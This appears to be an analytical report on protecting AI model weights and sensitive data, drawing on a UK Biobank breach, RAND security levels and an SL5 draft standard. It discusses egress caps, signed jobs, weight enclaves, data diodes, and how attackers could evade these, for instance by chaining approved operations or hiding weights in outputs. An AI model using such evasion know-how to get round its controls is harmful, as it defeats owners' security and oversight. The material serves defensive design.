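UK Biobank already knew that it could not check what left the platform. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England not to add family doctors' records until it could. It had decided against manual checking, which it expected to need more than 80 full-time staff, and was buying an automated system instead. Two months before the breach, it advertised for a developer in *"Airlock" Output Checking System OCS Decision Engine Development Partner* (2026).

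Other environments have relied on similar rules. In the Greater Manchester Care Record, a second analyst had to check results before anyone exported them, but the software did not enforce this, according to *The challenges of replication*. The operators planned to enforce an independent check in the next version.

### Older copies and a long closure

The platform also couldn't protect data that researchers had downloaded before 2024. About 1,500 institutions had been allowed to download it, and about 700 had not confirmed deleting their copies. Some researchers had also accidentally published records on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, when they uploaded the analysis code that journals often require them to share.

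Experts disagree about how much harm such leaks do. UK Biobank knows of no case in which someone identified a participant from its data without that participant's help. Rocher and Morley (2026), in *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, argue that UK Biobank has played down the danger and that people are often vulnerable to re-identification. Their paper came out on the day of the tip-off, so it concerns earlier leaks.

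On 23 April UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone, stopping all running analyses. It told more than 28,000 researchers to expect access again in early May. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, later announced a gradual reopening from September, but researchers commenting on the announcement were still waiting mid-month. By December the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) described the dataset as "reopening" in stages.

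Collins, who heads UK Biobank, said researchers wouldn't be able to download any results at first. A manual check with limited capacity would follow later in 2026, and an automated one by early 2027. The new controls will also block uploads from untrusted sources, according to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*. Building the check before the breach would probably have been much less disruptive than shutting out every researcher for months.

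The automated system will rate each file red, amber or green by how much it might reveal. How a person reviews an amber file will depend on a score for the researcher's past behaviour. This saves work, but the weakness is obvious after what happened in April, because someone using a trusted colleague's account would also get that colleague's score.

UK Biobank says a breach like April's "should no longer be possible" once it checks outputs. Checks could plausibly stop someone from exporting a plain table of patients, but UK Biobank warned in its own tender that manual checks are not failsafe. Checkers mostly look for honest mistakes, and it is much harder for them to catch someone who hides records inside an ordinary-looking chart.

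A trained AI model is also a difficult output to check. UK Biobank warns in its report that a model trained on participants' records might reproduce some of them if given the right prompt. A checker can't find those records by reading the model's weights.

Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the UK Biobank case to argue that oversight has to continue after a project gets approval, and that audit logs help only if an institution is accountable for what they show. An AI company has an advantage here because it employs its researchers and issues their devices, whereas UK Biobank had to ask hospitals abroad what their staff had done.

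### Patient records compared with model weights

Health databases and model weights are both large, and users mostly need only small results from them. But a leak of a few hundred bytes from a health database can do harm, because that is enough to reveal one person's diagnoses, while the same amount of a model's weights is useless.

This changes how much an egress limit can do. Suppose a table holds 100 entries for each of 500,000 people, at four bytes per entry. The table takes up 200 megabytes, or 0.02% of a terabyte of model weights. At a limit of 254 kilobits per second, copying out the weights would take a year, but copying out the table would take 105 minutes. A model's owner can therefore get much of the protection by counting the bytes that leave, while a health database needs someone to look inside every outgoing file.

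UK Biobank's whole genome sequences take up petabytes, thousands of times more than the terabyte model, and researchers could never download them. The listings that UK Biobank traced involved tables, not these sequences. The sequences' size may have helped protect them, or the sellers may have found tables easier to sell.

Training code and research ideas are also small, so human checking would suit them better than an egress limit. It would be harder than at ONS, where a statistician can apply a fixed rule, such as removing any count below five. No similar rule can identify the line in an experiment log that reveals a valuable training method, and a checker would need to know the method to recognise it.

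Checking would also take far more work. In an invented example, if 200 AI researchers each wanted to take out 20 files a day and each file took ten minutes to review, checkers would spend 667 hours a day on reviews. That would require about 83 full-time checkers, or twice as many if two people reviewed every file, as at ONS. AI researchers also often need to use one experiment's results to choose the next within hours, which would be impossible with a wait of fifteen working days.

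A company could avoid most of these requests by keeping code, logs and results on the hosted machines. ONS researchers can read their own results there immediately and need approval only to take them out. An AI company could do the same, and save human review for the few files that have to leave, such as a paper or code for a partner. (Finished models also have to reach the servers that answer customers, but that transfer can use a separate, tightly controlled route.)

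Keeping files on the hosted machines wouldn't stop anyone from recording the screen. But the people who took UK Biobank's tables apparently didn't need to do that, because they could still download them.

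## Narrower ways to work with the most valuable weights

The researchers whose projects leaked UK Biobank's tables had permission to read them, so the platform could only try to stop them from exporting the data. RAND (2024) recommends withholding that permission for model weights. From SL3 upwards, even authorised researchers would reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard, except in a few sealed rooms. A full remote desktop with the weight files in a folder does not meet this recommendation, however well the company protects the connection.

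### Fewer copies and harder interfaces

RAND's advice starts with limiting copies of the weights. At SL2, the weights stay on servers, and the company either blocks stray copies or regularly searches its network for them. At SL3, the company keeps the weights in a few central locations, perhaps one each for training, research and serving customers. Only 20 people can make another full copy, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. RAND calls centralising a prerequisite for many other controls, since a company can't guard a copy it doesn't know about. The laptop copies that Thiergart described in 2025 don't meet SL2, the level she thought most frontier companies were finishing work on.

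RAND suggests three kinds of interface for working with the remaining copies. The most restrictive is a short list of functions that the security team has checked. One function might accept text and return the model's answer. Another pair would let researchers run training experiments without seeing the weights. The first of the pair would take numbers as input and return the final layer's output, and the second would take corrections to that output and return the matching corrections to the input.

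Even a small function that returns one weight at a time can leak the whole model if someone calls it enough times. RAND also warns against letting researchers run the model with a loss function (the formula that scores its errors) of their own choosing, because the result could reveal a weight. Reading 500 billion weights one by one at 1,000 calls a second would take 16 years, but a function that returned long lists would be much faster. If the final layer produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, its output is about 5,000 times as large as the token's text. Reviewers therefore have to check how much data a function can return as well as read its code.

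Another kind of interface lets researchers run any code they like but limits how much data comes back, for example to 400 kilobytes an hour. That is enough for about 130 pages of text, but editing in Word over a remote desktop would use it up in 26 seconds. The limit works out to about 890 bits a second, and RAND estimates that a person can read at most about 100, so it leaves plenty of room for reading results. Over a year it allows 3.5 gigabytes, or 0.35% of the one-terabyte model, within the suggested ceiling of 1%.

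RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take a terabyte, but all 50 accounts together could take 600 gigabytes in a year, sixty times the suggested ceiling. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the file, because compressed or partial copies may work well enough. The 50 accounts could take that much in two months. Personal quotas are a good defence against one insider, but the company also needs a much lower limit on the total for all accounts.

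The most flexible option is an isolated network in a guarded room. Engineers there can run and see anything, but nobody may carry a device in or out, so they can take away only what they remember or write down. The room is expensive and hard to extend to many people. RAND would admit at most 50 people. RAND also noted that many existing workflows, including popular tools for debugging and for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), met none of its three sets of conditions. A company would have to rewrite those tools or move their users into the room.

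At SL4, simple hardware that can't run arbitrary programs replaces the software interface. Changes to the interface's code also wait at least a day for review, so that an attacker who has hacked several employees' devices can't propose and approve a change overnight.

At SL5, only systems that serve the finished model may have outside connections, and people do everything else "locally and in person". Read strictly, this advice rules out remote desktops for research on SL5 weights. For serving the model, RAND recommended developing something like a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a secret key without revealing it. The new device would hold the weights and answer prompts, but have no function for releasing the weights. RAND knew of no working version.

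### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force's draft (version 0.1, March 2026) allows slightly more. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their main intended case is a company whose models do its AI research. Such a company may gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, which would make strict isolation easier to accept.

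All the work happens on a network with no outside connections. It can span several sites, including an office in a city such as San Francisco, joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Most research happens on this outer network. AI models can write and run experiments there, in confined machines with few privileges, before humans have fully reviewed the code.

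The outer network contains "weight enclaves", separate groups of machines that hold the weights and the programs that need direct access to them, such as those for training, inference and interpretability. These are different from the enclaves in confidential computing, which are protected areas of a processor. The draft bans interactive coding in weight enclaves. Researchers write programs outside, the company tests and signs them, and the enclave's chips run only signed programs. Each enclave stays in a single building, behind the hardware cap on outgoing data.

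A signature shows that the company approved a program, but the program could still be harmful. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls the host computer could combine several approved operations into a sequence that leaks data. The chip could refuse any sequence that the company hasn't approved, or the company could merge small operations into larger blocks and verify each block as a whole. The draft leaves open whether such checks are practical for training and interpretability.

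Every computer that can reach protected information must be in a "Red Zone", a shielded room built to the standards that US intelligence agencies use for secret work. These rooms normally have no windows, and all equipment in them uses cables. The rules ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times.

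### Where a remote desktop still fits

The draft doesn't mention remote desktops, but its rules seem to allow their use between two secured rooms. A researcher in a Red Zone in San Francisco could use a desktop hosted in a Red Zone at a distant data centre. A laptop or thin client used at home would break the rules, even with perfect attestation, because it would have a network path to protected information from an unprotected room.

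The hosted desktop would also have to run on the outer network, because inside a weight enclave it would break the ban on interactive coding and its screen traffic would quickly use up the cap. The researcher could write a program on the desktop, submit it for signing and later read the results there. An attacker who took over the desktop could steal research code and tamper with new programs, but would still need the company's signature to run anything inside the enclave.

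Even this arrangement may not work over long distances. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether any long-distance link is safe from a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. They raise the question because of large transfers between enclaves, but a desktop in another city would depend on the same kind of link. If no such link is safe, researchers would have to work where the machines are.

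The staffing rules could be a bigger obstacle. The draft has five internal clearance levels, and only people with the highest, meant for custodians of the weights, may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Every access point is in a Red Zone, so a company with 300 researchers on the outer network would have to clear them all as custodians or escort them constantly. Some experts in RAND's 2024 study thought no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights. A lower clearance for rooms that connect only to the outer network would make the scheme much more practical.

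### Data centres with one-way links

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a building used only to run finished models. The design divides the systems into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. For example, an optical fibre might have a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so no software setting can reverse the flow.

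A normal remote desktop can't work through a single diode, because key presses have to go in while pictures come out. A service that answers questions also needs at least one path in and a separate path out. In a simple version, a request would enter through one diode, a fixed program would run the model on it, and the answer would leave through another. The receiver can't request lost data again, so the sender has to include spare copies or error-correcting codes.

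Diodes force everything that enters through one checkpoint and everything that leaves through another. Diodes alone don't stop weights from leaving, since a hacked program could still hide them in its answers. But they do make it harder to attack by trial and error, because an intruder who has to send each command in as a request may wait hours for a filtered answer, or get none, instead of seeing at once whether it worked, as they would in a live session.

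The plan also uses formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a system follows its specification. RAND applies them to the protocols that move data between the separate parts and to other critical components. A proof can rule out whole classes of programming mistakes, but not dangers that the specification leaves out. Proofs are also much easier for small, fixed programs than for a desktop operating system, which is a good reason to limit what the building is used for.

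*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a March presentation probably about the same project, explains some of the choices. Comer and Young describe listing the steps that an AI data centre has to carry out, then removing every step and feature it could do without. They chose fixed software, custom equipment, tight control over physical deliveries and as few people on site as possible, and they accepted delays and service interruptions. They see "limited upside" in adding controls to a general-purpose system, and remote desktops are among the most general-purpose systems.

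Keeping people out also helps because confidential computing protects poorly against a technician who can open the server. However, someone eventually has to replace broken parts, and locking the software makes it harder to fix a flaw or install a new model.

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends these data centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Emergency response is a surprising choice if the service tolerates delays, and Comer and Young don't say how long the delays might be. An hour's wait could be fine for an analyst who wants one long report, but an AI agent that had to exchange 200 messages with the outside world would need more than eight days if each took an hour.

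The August report says that companies could build such data centres today with proven technology, while RAND's 2024 study said SL5 was not possible at the time. Much of the difference is probably due to the August report's narrower scope. RAND's study also covered training, research and models that the public can use, all of which need more connections or more flexible software. The August report's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so its claim has yet to be tested on a real data centre.

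### Remote editors and notebooks

In a reply to Cale, Helm-Burger proposed using a remote editor or notebook on a cheap laptop instead of a full desktop. With a typical remote editor, the window and menus run on the client while a helper program runs on the server. The helper sends the text of any file the researcher opens. Programs also run on the server, which sends back their output. A notebook is similar, but the researcher types code into a web page and sees the results underneath.

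Sending text takes much less bandwidth than streaming a screen. Suppose a researcher opens 100 files of 20 kilobytes in a day and reads another 2 megabytes of output. That is 4 megabytes, compared with about 450 for a day of editing text on a remote desktop. If 1,000 researchers worked this way, a thief who used their combined allowance would need 250 days to take a terabyte, compared with just over two days with remote desktops.

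This advantage depends on a cap on data transfer. A remote editor's connection can usually carry any file, and many editors let users download files with a click, so without a cap the connection could be a faster way to steal weights than the screen.

For code, the editor is less secure than a remote desktop, even with a cap, because the client receives the exact text, which malware can save and search. At 5 megabits a second, the 20,000-line training pipeline from the earlier example would arrive in 1.3 seconds, and an attacker wouldn't need to film the screen and convert the pictures back into text. Helm-Burger wanted to prevent users from saving files locally. That would stop accidental copies, but malware that controls the client could still read the text from memory.

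The editor also runs more code on the client. Many researchers install extensions that colour the text or suggest the next line, and each can contain a flaw or send text elsewhere. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list leaks through autocomplete and coding assistants among the ways to steal AI research, and at their fourth level they ban assistants that don't run locally. RAND mentions that the breach of the password manager LastPass began with an old flaw in media software that was on an employee's personal computer and had nothing to do with the employee's sensitive work.

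Helm-Burger suggested using a Chromebook, which would reduce this risk. RAND also gives Chromebooks as an example of a device that offers attackers fewer ways in than an ordinary computer. But the editor, like a remote desktop, still lets the user run commands on the server, so it would also have to stay out of a weight enclave.

### Five designs compared

The table compares the main ways of working with hosted weights. The figure for batch jobs assumes that each result is limited to 1 megabyte and that the company runs 100 jobs a day.

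| Design | Outgoing capacity | User's freedom | Dependence on the client | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full desktop | Up to about 20 megabits/s per user in normal use | Any program the account allows | High: a hacked client can see the screen and give commands | General research away from the weights |
| Remote editor | About 4 megabytes a day for text, but no built-in limit | Any code the account can run | Very high: the client also receives exact copies of files | Programming on less secret projects |
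| Text-only API | About 3 kilobits/s per conversation | Prompts only | Medium: a hacked client can read answers and send prompts | Using a finished model |
| Signed batch job | 100 megabytes a day in total, or 27 years per terabyte | Any program the company approves | Lower: a hacked client can alter a program before review | Training and experiments on the weights |
| One-way delivery | Whatever the outgoing link and release schedule allow | Requests that fixed software accepts | Lower: a hacked client can change requests and read answers, but has no live session | A few high-stakes uses that can wait |

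These capacities do little to limit leaks unless something outside the user's control enforces them. A text-only API can leak as fast as a desktop if an attacker takes over its server and the network has no rate cap. A signed job protects the weights only if the person who approves it understands the code, and a reviewer who signs 50 programs a day may miss the one that hides data in its results.

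A company can combine designs rather than choose one for everyone. Researchers could write code on a hosted desktop, query the model through a text-only API and submit a signed job when they need the weights themselves. Each connection would have its own limit.

### The cost to research

Measures that slow down research were among the most controversial in both RAND studies. The experts in the 2024 study disagreed about how much such measures would help at SL4 and SL5 and how burdensome they would be. Some thought limiting a system's output was extremely useful and hardly affected legitimate work, while others thought it was ineffective and very disruptive. RAND suggests that better interfaces can make such measures less disruptive, because researchers who get what they need from a narrow interface don't miss direct access.

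The ban on interactive coding would probably hurt most during debugging. Suppose a researcher normally tries five versions of a program a day, but testing and signing each version now takes until the next morning. A typo could then delay the work by a day, and a problem that needed 100 attempts would take 100 working days instead of 20.

Much of this delay is avoidable. A researcher could first debug the program on a small, less secret model on the outer network, much as OpenSAFELY's users test their code on made-up patient records. The company could also approve a general program once and let researchers change harmless settings, such as the number of training steps. This works less well for interpretability, where a researcher often decides what to measure next after seeing something unexpected in the large model.

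Slower research takes more computing power as well as more time. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a company whose methods fell two months behind would need about 19% more computing power for the same result. It could lose a much larger lead if its methods were stolen, so whether slower research is worth accepting depends heavily on how likely the company thinks a theft is.

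Bringing information in would be slow too. Thiergart and colleagues require all outside data to wait in a separate area for screening, because a file could contain text or code designed to corrupt a model. A researcher couldn't look up an error message in a browser or on a phone, and might have to walk to another room to do it. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge in their draft that current screening can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker, so protection would be incomplete even with these delays.

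The draft leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, whether a private company can vet employees well enough without government help, and whether a company's certification of its own secure rooms means much. Several of these questions affect how a company should build, and construction can take years. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. A company that wants that option may have to start building before it knows the final requirements.
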